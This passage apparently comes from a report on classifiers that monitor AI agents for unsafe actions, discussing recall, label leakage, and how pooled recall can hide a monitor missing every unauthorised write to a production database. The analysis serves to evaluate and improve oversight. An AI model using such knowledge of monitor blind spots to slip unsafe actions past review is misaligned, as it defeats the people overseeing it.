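The examples raised recall by 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points for all 23 models that Beno could compare directly. Part of that gain may only reflect agreement with the labels, because the models that wrote the examples also worked from the rulebook used for labelling. Beno acknowledges that a miss under the short definition may be a reasonable, narrower reading of the rule. On 16 new scenarios, Jev with examples had 95.6 percent recall and interrupted 4 of 60 harmless actions.

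As with the merged kinds of robot failure, pooled recall can be high even when the classifier misses every case under one rule. The test set had 330 positives for sending data to an outside server but only 16 for writing to a production database. At a recall of 98.2 percent, Jev missed about 29 of the 1,610 positives, so it could have missed all 16 database writes.

These models return probabilities, so in principle a developer could set each rule's threshold according to how harmful a miss would be. Beno used 0.5 throughout and did not test whether the probabilities were calibrated. For example, a threshold of 0.5 gives an unauthorised write to a production database the same weight as an unnecessary question to the user.
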